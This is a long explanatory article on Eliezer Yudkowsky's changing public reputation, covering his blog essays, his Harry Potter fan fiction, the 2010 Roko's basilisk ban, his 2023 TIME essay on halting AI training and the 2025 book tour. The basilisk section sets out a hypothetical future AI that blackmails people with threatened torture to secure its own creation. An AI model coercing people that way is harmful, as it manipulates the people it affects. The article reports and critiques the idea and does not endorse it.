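# How Eliezer Yudkowsky's public image changed, from the Sequences to the 2025 book tour

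## His image before 2023: blog essays, fan fiction and Roko's basilisk

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and AI researcher. He left school in the eighth grade, never attended high school or college, and taught himself the subjects he later wrote about, including decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and based in Berkeley, California. In February 2009 he started LessWrong, a community blog on reasoning and AI. The movement that formed around LessWrong and a few related blogs, mostly among people in the San Francisco Bay Area, is known as the rationalist community. Yudkowsky was an early advocate of the view that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at every kind of mental task, could wipe out humanity even without malice.

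Yudkowsky had a public image long before March 2023, when TIME printed his call for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He created much of it deliberately, through a series of blog essays and a very long Harry Potter fan fiction novel, and added to it by accident when he deleted a forum post in 2010.

### The essays and the novel

Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog sponsored by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. His posts there and on LessWrong make up the Sequences, essays on why people reason badly and how they might do better. Their recurring subjects are Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far evidence should shift a belief, and the cognitive biases that psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman had catalogued. In 2015 MIRI published more than 300 of the essays as an ebook, *Rationality: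 From AI to Zombies*.

Some readers of the essays became active in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where their money or careers will do the most good. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. Press coverage of the site was mixed. Business Insider ran a friendly piece in 2011 on what readers could learn from it. A year later, Nitasha Tiku wrote in the New York Observer that its futurism was better suited to a 3D multiplex than a graduate seminar, and that the name "rationalists" made it harder to dismiss the group as a doomsday cult.

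*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) reached a different and probably much younger audience. Yudkowsky posted the first chapter on FanFiction.Net on 28 February 2010 and the last on 14 March 2015, for a total of 122 chapters and over 660,000 words. In his version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, who teaches the boy science at home, and Harry arrives at Hogwarts wanting to run experiments on magic. The story's lessons are largely those of the Sequences. Of 1,636 LessWrong readers who answered a survey in 2013, a quarter had found the site through the novel.

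The book got better reviews than fan fiction usually does. The science fiction author David Brin called it "subtle and dramatic and stimulating", and the legal scholar William Baude told Washington Post readers that it was the best Harry Potter book ever written. In 2011 Daniel Snyder of The Atlantic reported an uproar among fan-fiction readers, who thought it either brilliant or blasphemous. David Whelan of Vice praised the writing in 2015 but wondered whether the story was a vehicle for a belief system. James Miller, an economist who had given money to Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in his 2012 book *Singularity Rising* that the novel was excellent marketing for a message that sounded pseudoscientific. He thought the strategy "profoundly arrogant" because it assumed that more rational people would come to share Yudkowsky's opinions, though Miller himself thought those opinions correct.

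HPMOR kept its following after it ended. In 2018 more than 7,000 people in Russia paid a total of about $175,000 for a printed translation, and an organiser who had planned to print 1,000 copies printed about 21,000.

The few profiles of Yudkowsky were rather indulgent. CNBC ran one in August 2012 titled *5 Minutes With a Visionary*, and Scientific American's blog network published a 2016 interview titled *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The word "visionary" complimented him without endorsing his conclusions. John Horgan, who conducted the 2016 interview, began by grouping him with the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, as smart people whose beliefs Horgan found preposterous. Horgan thought Yudkowsky's writing had the "arrogance of the autodidact", but counted that as part of its charm. He also admitted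 that their first interview, in 2008, had gone badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the best-known prophet of a technological "Singularity".

In the interview, Horgan asked Yudkowsky why he was wrong to call the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that you cannot forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. If an AI can improve its own design, he argued, its ability will grow faster and faster if each improvement makes a larger one possible, but growth will peter out if each makes only a smaller one possible. The outcome depends on the nature of algorithms, and some people's escapism tells you very little about it. He thought the available evidence leaned towards accelerating growth, partly because computer chess had not hit diminishing returns at the human level. Asked what he would do as king of the world, he said that no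 law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet already full of computers. That answer is in tension with the essay he wrote for TIME seven years later.

### Readers he reached through other people

Yudkowsky's ideas also reached people who would never have read Harry Potter fan fiction, usually through books by other writers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited him in the 2009 edition of their undergraduate textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They described his proposal that designers should build friendliness, a desire not to harm humans, into a system from the start, while recognizing that their design may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. Russell and Norvig treated his ideas as they would any other author's, and included the objection that an intelligence explosion may be impossible if there are hard limits on how efficiently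 any algorithm can solve certain problems. The work they cited was his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 Oxford University Press volume co-edited by Nick Bostrom.

Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, did more than anyone to bring the argument to respectable readers. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* explained the intelligence explosion at length and cited Yudkowsky on one reason people misjudge it. We tend to put the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, but on a scale of all possible minds they would be at almost the same point. An AI could therefore seem stuck below human level for years, then pass the whole human range in what looks like a single jump. Even RationalWiki, a volunteer-written site critical of both men, records in its entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* that Bostrom thanked Yudkowsky in the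 acknowledgements and quoted him in the text.

The press treated Bostrom and Yudkowsky very differently, though their views on AI overlapped a great deal. Vox covered Bostrom's book on 19 August 2014, and Ron Czapala (2014) shared the article on an electronics forum under the headline *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all*, which put Bostrom's job title before the alarming claim. In November 2015 the New Yorker gave Bostrom a full-length profile, *The Doomsday Invention*. Its earlier notice of Yudkowsky's novel, as quoted in the LessWrong thread *You appear to be winning this round, so what's the problem?*, called the book "a thousand-page online 'fanfic' text". Bostrom had a chair at Oxford, while Yudkowsky's platform was LessWrong, a forum that was in the news in the summer of 2014 because of Roko's basilisk.

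### Roko's post and the ban

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko published a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". It combined two of Yudkowsky's ideas. One was coherent extrapolated volition, his 2004 proposal that a safe superintelligence should pursue what people would want under ideal conditions of knowledge and moral judgement. The other was timeless decision theory.

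In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, each player should defect, because defecting pays more whatever the other does. A player should defect even against an exact copy of himself, although the copy will make the same choice, so each gets $1 when they could have had $10 each. Under Yudkowsky's theory, a player can take the link between the two choices into account, so the copies cooperate.

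Roko saw that the players need not live at the same time. The Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong, explains his reasoning with a present-day Alice and a future AI, Bob. If Alice understands Bob well enough to predict that he will punish her for not helping him, the threat affects her now, even though nobody has built him yet. Bob might carry out the threat if he followed timeless decision theory. He never would if he followed causal decision theory, since punishing Alice cannot change what she did, and Alice would know that. A benevolent Bob would have a motive, because people die every day that he is not there to save them. He might therefore have committed in advance to punishing anyone who knew about the danger from AI and gave less than all their spare income to averting it. The threat could not influence someone who had never imagined Bob, so reading the post seemed to be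 what exposed people to it. One commenter was reminded of David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which an image kills those who look at it, and by early 2011 the argument was known as Roko's basilisk.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments, partly in capitals, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He argued that only thinking about such an AI in enough detail could give it a reason to follow through on its threat, and that the obvious policy was to accept fair bargains with distant minds and ignore all blackmail. He said he was banning the post because it might give people nightmares (Roko had mentioned that someone at the institute already had them) and because it might give distant superintelligences a motive to act on the threat, though he doubted anyone knew enough for that to happen.

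Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours, according to *Roko's basilisk*, RationalWiki's long and hostile entry. He wrote in a notice that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false. Roko deleted his own contributions and left. A few months later he wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas".

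LessWrong's ban on discussing the basilisk lasted five years, until October 2015. During that time, moderators deleted comments on the subject, most of them rebuttals. Readers frightened by the argument lost access to the arguments against it, and some wrote to RationalWiki's editors for help. The editors had been nearly alone in covering the episode. Working from fragments, they expanded a paragraph into an article with a section to reassure worried readers. An early anonymous contributor had inferred from the deletions that the people on LessWrong believed in the idea, and that impression persisted.

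Claims about the harm to readers grew as they were repeated. Roko had written of one person with nightmares, which Yudkowsky turned into damage to "at least some readers" in his notice. By July 2012 the New York Observer had heard that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown. Wikipedia later credited Yudkowsky with saying that several had, but a former Wikipedia administrator checked the three cited sources and found the claim in none of them. In June 2014 a MetaFilter member posted RationalWiki's most serious sentences, about readers in distress and readers trying to erase their traces from a future AI, under the title *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014).

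A month later, on 17 July, Slate published David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", which is a little more careful than its title. Auerbach wrote that Yudkowsky suppressed the basilisk because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he expected the basilisk to exist. Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation within weeks. But Auerbach also wrote that at least some LessWrong members accepted every premise the threat required, and he had little evidence for this beyond the site's moderation. In August, Business Insider told readers that the moral was to help the robots improve the world or be killed by them.

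### The explanation and the correction

Yudkowsky answered on Reddit that August. He wrote that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, called him an idiot and deleted the post. He said he was shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly posted it on the public internet. It had not occurred to him that Roko's version might be right, but he worried that some unknown variant might work. Since readers had nothing to gain from the idea, he saw no reason to leave it up. He was treating it as an information hazard, which is information that can harm people simply by being known or spread.

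He also explained why he thought the basilisk fails. Once the AI exists, torturing people uses up resources and gains it nothing. A decision theory like his own might get around that objection, but he had a second. The AI does best if you believe the threat and it never spends resources carrying it out, so you would have reason to fear it only if you knew its inner workings well enough to rule out a bluff. As far as he could tell, "literally nobody on Earth" had that knowledge, himself included. He said there were further obstacles but declined to name them in case somebody found a way round, which was consistent of him but unlikely to end a rumour about forbidden knowledge.

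Yudkowsky's own readers criticised how he handled the basilisk. That November the webcomic xkcd made a passing joke about it, and Yudkowsky responded on Reddit with a long attack on RationalWiki, which nobody there had mentioned. In the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd*, people told him that his tone was wrong, that he should have explained himself years earlier, and that he had little reason to complain about people learning the story from RationalWiki when he had banned them from discussing it on his own site. One proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI. Another was grateful for the episode because it had stopped him idealising Yudkowsky. Several had been removed from a LessWrong Facebook group after joining threads about the Slate article. Yudkowsky replied that he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, including those who mocked the basilisk.

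The fullest correction came in October 2015, when LessWrong lifted the ban and put up a reference page. Rob Bensinger, a contributor to the site, wrote a post to go with it. He pointed out that most LessWrong users who saw Roko's argument had rejected it, and that Roko had offered it as a reason not to build the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind, never as a reason to give money to AI research. When a commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to send a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

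The correction about Roko's purpose holds. Even *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile source, quotes him asking for a design that "can't use negative incentives". It also reports that his post offered worried donors a cheap way to comply. They could buy a lottery ticket and commit themselves to giving any winnings to AI research, on the theory that they would win in some branch of the quantum universe. When asked whether he was doing this himself, Roko said "sure". So he was arguing against the AI while also hedging against it, but he was not using it to raise funds, and Bensinger could find no example of anyone who had.

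LessWrong users differed in how seriously they took the argument. A 2016 community survey asked whether people had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of about 1,600 who answered, 79.4% said no, 11.8% said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 8.8%, or 142 people, simply said yes. The respondents were self-selected, and feeling anxious about the argument doesn't mean believing it. Still, 142 is more than the "only a few" that defenders of the site liked to cite, and RationalWiki's editors quote a former MIRI advocacy director who in 2013 called it foolish not to take the idea seriously. The forum as a whole was not in terror, but some of its members were frightened, and the ban on discussing the basilisk served them worst.

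Yudkowsky's account of his own motives is harder to check. His 2010 comment partly fits it, since he said even then that blackmail of this kind should be ignored. But his second reason for the ban was to avoid giving superintelligences a motive for it, and he told onlookers that what Roko had done might give them one. For several years nearly everyone had only this comment to go by, and they could fairly conclude that he thought the danger was real. He did think some version of it might be. In 2014 he conceded that he should have said clearly that he did not believe Roko's version.

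The criticism of his judgement mostly holds up. Bensinger put it best, arguing that if Yudkowsky thought somebody might repair the argument, he should not have made a scene about it on a public thread, and if he didn't, a five-year ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with dangerous information. Critics were also right that the argument drew on his ideas. He said on Reddit that the "fiasco" had happened on LessWrong because he was the author of the decision theory.

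Yudkowsky's correction never became as well known as the story of the basilisk. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler treated the basilisk as a case of implicit religion, in which secular commitments take a religious form. The same spring, it reached the gossip pages. Elon Musk had thought of a pun on "Rococo" and "Roko", found that the musician Grimes had already used it in a 2015 video, and wrote to her; in May 2018 they appeared at the Met Gala as a couple. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* explained the joke by retelling the story and quoted Yudkowsky's 2010 outburst. The quotation runs from "you idiot" straight to the complaint about people who cannot keep quiet, omitting the lines in which he tells everybody to ignore such threats. The article also omits his 2014 explanation.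 As late as July 2026, the West Coast Stat Views post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* presented the basilisk as something people believe.

In February 2018, three months before the Met Gala, Sam Harris released a podcast episode with Yudkowsky. The description of Making Sense's *Bonus Questions* (2018) introduces Yudkowsky as a decision theorist and computer scientist, and the first publication it lists is a chapter he wrote with Nick Bostrom for a Cambridge handbook.

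## How he reached major news outlets in 2023

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". He thought humanity was very unlikely to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to want what its makers intend, and so would probably not survive. He wrote that people should try to help humanity die with a little more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, doubling the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts for as much as doubling them from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10, so work that will almost certainly fail can still be worth doing.

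Some readers could not tell whether he was serious. He later endorsed a clarification that the only jokes were the title and one answer that half pretended the whole post was a prank. Another LessWrong user replied with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, objecting less to the forecast than to the slogan, which they said sounded "demotivating and depressing". Someone else said the post had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on mental health. Everyone in this discussion already knew what MIRI was and why it worried about AI.

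Within a year he was making much the same forecast in TIME. His opinion had hardly changed, but AI had become a news subject. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Microsoft added a similar chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March. Reporters needed people who could tell them whether AI was dangerous, and Yudkowsky had been giving the most alarming answer for two decades.

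### Altman's posts and the first podcasts

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI and with helping DeepMind, later Google's AI laboratory, get funding when few investors took the idea seriously. He also called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* quotes those words and separately reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

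Altman's compliment was odd, since Yudkowsky wanted AGI stopped. In a newsletter about the exchange, reposted on a blog as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), the Bloomberg reporter Ellen Huet suggested that Altman might be trolling Yudkowsky by telling him he had hastened what he most feared. Yudkowsky said he could not know whether this was true, and Altman declined to comment. Later that month Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes, and Huet concluded that the feud might be milder than it looked. Whatever Altman meant, the head of the best-known AI company had publicly said that Yudkowsky mattered to the industry's history.

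Huet also wrote a longer feature, *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse* (2023), for the 13 March issue of Bloomberg Businessweek. It opens with a woman who first read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel at 14 and goes on to allegations of abuse in the circles around effective altruism. Readers new to Yudkowsky could therefore first learn of him through his ideas or through the troubles of the movement he had helped to create.

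Yudkowsky also appeared on podcasts. On 20 February, the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released a long interview in which he said he had lost nearly all hope that humanity would handle AI responsibly. He recalled crying alone at night after OpenAI was founded and thinking, "We will not rise above." Soon afterwards, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he was having "a bit of AI existential angst". Yudkowsky replied that many things Musk could do to relieve it would make matters worse. Lex Fridman, who hosts one of the most popular technology podcasts, had already said publicly that he would love to talk to Yudkowsky, and on 30 March he released a conversation with him that lasted more than three hours.

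### What the TIME essay proposed

In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky did not sign. His essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), appeared on TIME's website on 29 March. The author's note described him as a decision theorist who had worked on the alignment of AGI since 2001 and was "widely regarded as a founder of the field".

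Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a six-month pause was better than nothing but far too short. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to reach the AI of 2023, and he argued that making a superintelligence safe could easily take at least half that long. People in other fields can learn from failure and try again, but he thought the safety work would have to succeed the first time because a failure would kill everyone. He also thought many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but carried on because they believed somebody else would build the technology if they quit, so he said governments would have to stop everyone at once.

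His proposal began with an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, the long computations that produce the most powerful models, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He might have allowed AI trained only for biology, but would drop even that if it complicated matters. Countries would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used for training, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, and lower it over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

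Most of the later argument was about enforcement. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He asked them to make preventing extinction by AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and said allied nuclear powers should be prepared "to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was what it took to reduce the risk from large training runs.

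Yudkowsky doubted that any government would do this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him the day after the essay came out and asked what the point of it was. Yudkowsky said he had assumed the idea had no popular support until friends told him that people outside the technology industry often reacted to the danger by saying "maybe we shouldn't do that", and it then seemed undignified not to try. His friends' impression fit a poll from about that time, in which 46% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end human life on Earth, though such concern does not imply support for airstrikes.

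### The question at the White House

The essay reached the White House within a day, when a reporter asked President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about it at her briefing on Thursday 30 March. Several accounts of the exchange are wrong, usually because they say the reporter asked Biden himself. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), gives the reporter's first name as Peter. Abe Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means...*, identified him in the Independent as Peter Doocy of Fox News. However, Asher gave the day as Friday and wrote that Jean-Pierre was replying to a letter from MIRI, when she was talking about the Future of Life Institute's open letter.

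Doocy began with that letter and asked whether the administration would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre pointed to its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" for managing the risks. Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was predicting that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others laughed, and she complimented his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She repeated that a comprehensive process was in place.

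He tried once more, asking whether Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware. She said the administration was taking the matter very seriously and did not want to get ahead of its findings. She then thanked him "for the drama" and moved on. The next reporter went back to the subject of an American journalist detained in Russia, calling it "a little more serious topic".

A forecast that had mostly circulated on LessWrong a year earlier had now come up in the White House briefing room. It drew a laugh, and Jean-Pierre gave a prepared answer but announced no change of policy. Nobody mentioned Yudkowsky or TIME by name.

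### The nuclear headline

On 31 March Matthew Gault covered the essay for VICE under the headline "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI". Gault wrote that Yudkowsky wanted the world to bomb the GPU clusters and "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop their research. He also reminded readers of Roko's basilisk, which he called Yudkowsky's "previous claim to fame around AI".

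The claim about threatening to nuke countries is false. Yudkowsky proposed an airstrike and wanted governments to accept the risk of nuclear retaliation. The headline is closer to the truth, because he did rank preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war. But it makes him seem to prefer nuclear war to more capable AI, because it omits that he expected this kind of AI to kill everyone, while a nuclear war might leave survivors.

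Yudkowsky replied on Twitter, and the notes he wrote on 30 and 31 March now accompany a copy of the TIME essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He denied suggesting nuclear strikes and said the taboo on using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. He meant that allies should be ready to destroy a dangerous datacentre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. He wanted the allies to announce this well in advance, because he thought both world wars had started partly because countries were unclear about what would make them fight.

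Some people accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He replied that every law and treaty ultimately depends on force, and that he had only been frank about the consequences. He did not endorse attacks by private individuals, which are different from a state's use of force to uphold a law.

Yudkowsky's reading fits the words of the essay better than Gault's does. He was less convincing when he said that the meaning would be clear to anyone who had not been lied to about it, because he had mentioned airstrikes, a shooting war and a full nuclear exchange in two consecutive paragraphs and left readers to work out who would use which weapons.

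Gault's practical objection is harder to answer. He pointed out that neither China nor the United States would let another country bomb a datacentre on its soil without responding. Yudkowsky conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them and that attacking an outsider would be extraordinary. He offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. When a member of the Effective Altruism Forum cited the same raid and a later Israeli strike on Syria, another pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. Neither strike is therefore a precedent for attacking a nuclear power, the case Yudkowsky most needed to defend. He did not expect his plan to be adopted anyway, and wrote, "I expect that we all die."

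His natural allies were divided in the forum's discussion thread, also titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. One commenter admitted the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but he put it below 20% himself and called the proposal "absolutely insane". Rob Bensinger, who had written LessWrong's correction about the basilisk, thought Yudkowsky was only being honest about what it would mean to treat AI as more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

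They also disagreed about how outsiders would react to the essay. One member predicted that it would fail, cost the field credibility and alienate people. He softened this view when he saw how far the essay had spread, and noted that Jeff Bezos had just followed Yudkowsky on Twitter. Another member sent it to four friends with no connection to effective altruism or AI. The first could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone but thought that the experts' fears justified slowing down drastically. The second also favoured safeguards but found the essay overwrought and thought its argument skipped steps. The sample was tiny, and the member said these friends were not typical TIME readers, but their reactions suggest that someone could accept much of the warning without being won over by the writing.

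### Interviews, a TED talk and the lists

Patel released his interview with Yudkowsky in April. It ran for about four hours, and Yudkowsky used it to discuss ideas the essay had left out, such as his hope that making people smarter might be safer than making AI smarter, though he called this a "Hail Mary" pass. When Patel suggested that an AI trained on human writing was at least more likely to turn out well than one with no human influence, Yudkowsky allowed that it might be ten times more likely, "0% instead of 0%". He meant that multiplying a tiny chance by ten still leaves a tiny chance, but a listener who was not already persuaded could easily have taken his answer for a refusal to discuss the question.

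A sympathetic user who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum called it the most accessible in-depth introduction to Yudkowsky's thinking they had seen, and said they had learned his views more efficiently from it than from his posts. They thought he had done "relatively well" but could use some help with PR, because the public and policymakers had different norms from his usual audience. They also wanted to see him debate well-informed opponents, such as the economist Tyler Cowen or Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist.

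In April he also gave a talk at the TED conference that was much shorter than the podcasts. In a strategy update the following year, MIRI recommended the talk to newcomers and said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. Nate Soares, a senior MIRI researcher, had already written in 2020 that the research push the institute began in 2017 had "largely failed". By 2024, speaking to the public was becoming MIRI's main work, and Yudkowsky was its best-known member.

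In May, The New Yorker took him more seriously than it had when it wrote about his novel earlier. Matthew Hutson's "Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?" used Yudkowsky's comparison between warnings about AI and fire alarms. In a well-known experiment, most people sitting in a room filling with smoke didn't report it, because the others seemed calm. An alarm would have made it acceptable to leave, but Yudkowsky had argued that nobody has the authority to sound one for AI. Hutson also quoted the airstrike sentence as an example of how extreme the measures for stopping AI might have to be.

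In September TIME named Yudkowsky one of the 100 most influential people in AI, and the New York Times and the Washington Post put him on their own lists of leading figures in the field. The lists are good evidence that editors now thought readers should know who he was, but they don't show that editors believed him or that readers trusted him. TIME's list also included Altman, who was building what Yudkowsky wanted banned, and LeCun, who dismissed fears of extinction. And if Altman was right in February, Yudkowsky was influential partly because he had sped up the technology he was trying to stop.

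## The 2025 book campaign and his public appearances in 2026

In May 2025 Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, announced that he and Yudkowsky had written a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued, as Yudkowsky had in TIME, that any superintelligence companies build with something like current methods will kill everyone, so governments must stop those companies. Soares (2025) told LessWrong readers in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that this time they had a professional publisher, which neither the Sequences nor HPMOR had. Little, Brown and Company would publish the book on 16 September. It was about 60,000 words long, less than a tenth of the length of HPMOR.

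One reader asked why, if the threat was imminent, everyone had to wait four months for the book. A MIRI employee replied that publishers rarely move faster and that a self-published book would probably have had a much smaller audience.

### How the campaign presented him

Soares asked LessWrong readers to preorder the book. Preorders count towards first-week sales, which determine a book's place on the bestseller lists, and they affect how many copies the publisher prints. The publisher had told him that 10,000 preorders would give the book a good chance of making the list and 20,000 would be a big deal. He also asked readers with famous friends to seek endorsements by 30 May, in time to print them in the book. MIRI invited people who preordered to an online talk between Soares and the blogger Tim Urban in August and a session with both authors in September. It also held a competition to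 design advertisements. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentioned in *AI #134* that he saw an advert for the book on the subway in publication week.

Some LessWrong users thought the cover looked cheap. One objected that the authors' names were far too large, since names that size only make sense for a writer with an enormous readership and "even Yudkowsky doesn't have that". Another guessed that the large names were partly meant to make the two men known.

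Soares also changed how Yudkowsky sounded. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had read a draft, called the book by far the clearest account of Yudkowsky's beliefs in a blog post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought Soares had "sanded down the infamously brusque rough edges" of his co-author's style. Yudkowsky's admirers had been saying since 2023 that he needed this kind of help. Aaronson gave some of the credit to events, which now supplied real examples for arguments that used to be abstract. In 2008 Aaronson, like most of his colleagues, had found Yudkowsky's worries comically premature.

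The endorsements came from well outside the rationalist community. The actor Stephen Fry wanted to stand over every political and corporate leader until they had read the book. Fiona Hill, a former senior director at the White House National Security Council, called it "a serious book in every respect". Former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and a retired three-star general also endorsed it. In *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post from before publication, the writer admitted assuming that few people would publicly back such a blunt title, but now thought this might be much less true.

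But some endorsers made weaker claims than the book's title. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist and Turing Award winner, called its scenario "thought-provoking" and said that exploring such possibilities brings important risks to light. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, recommended the book for understanding why many people worry. Neither wrote that he expected everyone to die. Their endorsements are good evidence that serious people thought Yudkowsky worth reading, a recognition he had lacked when Bostrom had Oxford's backing, but weaker evidence that they agreed with him.

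Hachette, which owns Little, Brown, describes him on its author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, as one of the founding researchers of AGI alignment. Nearly everything else on the page is about attention he had received: the TIME, New York Times and Washington Post lists, his TED talk, seven publications, from The New Yorker to The Economist, that had "discussed or interviewed" him, and finally his nearly 200,000 followers on X. The page doesn't mention HPMOR, LessWrong or MIRI. The publications that "discussed" him include Bloomberg, whose 2023 feature was far from flattering about the movement around him.

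### Doomer, preacher, prophet

On 5 September WIRED published Steven Levy's article about Yudkowsky and his co-author under the headline "The Doomers Who Insist AI Will Kill Us All". A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end humanity, and the term is rarely a compliment. Levy wrote that their scenarios seemed too bizarre to be true, but he could not be certain they were wrong.

A week later the New York Times published *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a profile of Yudkowsky by its technology columnist Kevin Roose. It begins with their first meeting, when Yudkowsky told Roose there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI was going to kill him. Roose called Yudkowsky "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher" and described the book as a mass-market version of what Yudkowsky and Soares had been telling AI insiders for years.

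Roose told readers much more about Yudkowsky's past than Hachette did, including a good deal about how he had changed his mind. The young Yudkowsky liked science fiction, taught himself computing and dreamed of building an AGI. In 2005 he moved, hoping to create a friendly AI that would serve humanity, but the more he learned, the less possible it seemed. He concluded that intelligence and friendliness are independent, so a very capable machine need not be kind, and that a machine can harm people while pursuing a different goal. He also worried that an AI might become superintelligent very quickly. Roose covered his views up to 2022 and "death with dignity". This history makes it harder to dismiss Yudkowsky as someone who had always disliked technology, since he once wanted to build the kind of machine he now wants banned.

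Yudkowsky granted that AI was useful in fields such as education, but he did not think the benefits were worth risking human extinction. Lost jobs and the delusions some people develop while talking to chatbots were not his priority. Roose was not persuaded, and he thought a treaty to stop AI was unrealistic, especially under a Trump administration so committed to the technology. He expected little to change without an obvious catastrophe. Still, he advised readers not to ignore Yudkowsky, because the AI companies did not understand how their own language models worked.

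Earlier interviewers had called Yudkowsky a visionary. "Prophet" and "preacher" are closer to the New York Observer's 2012 talk of a doomsday cult, and they describe how strongly he believes something but not whether he knows what he is talking about. But the New York Times had now given him a profile of his own, ten years after The New Yorker profiled Bostrom.

### The tour and the bestseller list

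The American edition came out on 16 September 2025 and the British one two days later. Yudkowsky and Soares shared the interviews, as MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) and its posts on the social network Bluesky show. Soares made most of the live appearances. He spoke without Yudkowsky at an evening event at Manny's in San Francisco (*Nate Soares*), at the University of Texas at Austin, where Aaronson (2026) hosted him, at Harvard University (*Harvard Science Book Talk*, 2026), and at Harvard Law School the next day (*A Conversation with Nate Soares*, 2026).

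| Date | Appearance | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2025 | Online talk with Tim Urban for people who had preordered | Soares |
| By 16 September | Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast | Yudkowsky |
| By 16 September | Interview with Semafor, a news site | Both |
| By 16 September | War Room, Steve Bannon's podcast | Soares |
| By 20 September | CNN, ABC News Live and War Room | MIRI names both, without saying who did which |
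| 26 September | Politics and Prose, a bookshop in Washington | Soares |
| 28 October | Manny's, San Francisco | Soares |
| 10 February 2026 | University of Texas at Austin | Soares |
| 11 March | Harvard Science Center | Soares |
| 12 March | Harvard Law School | Soares |

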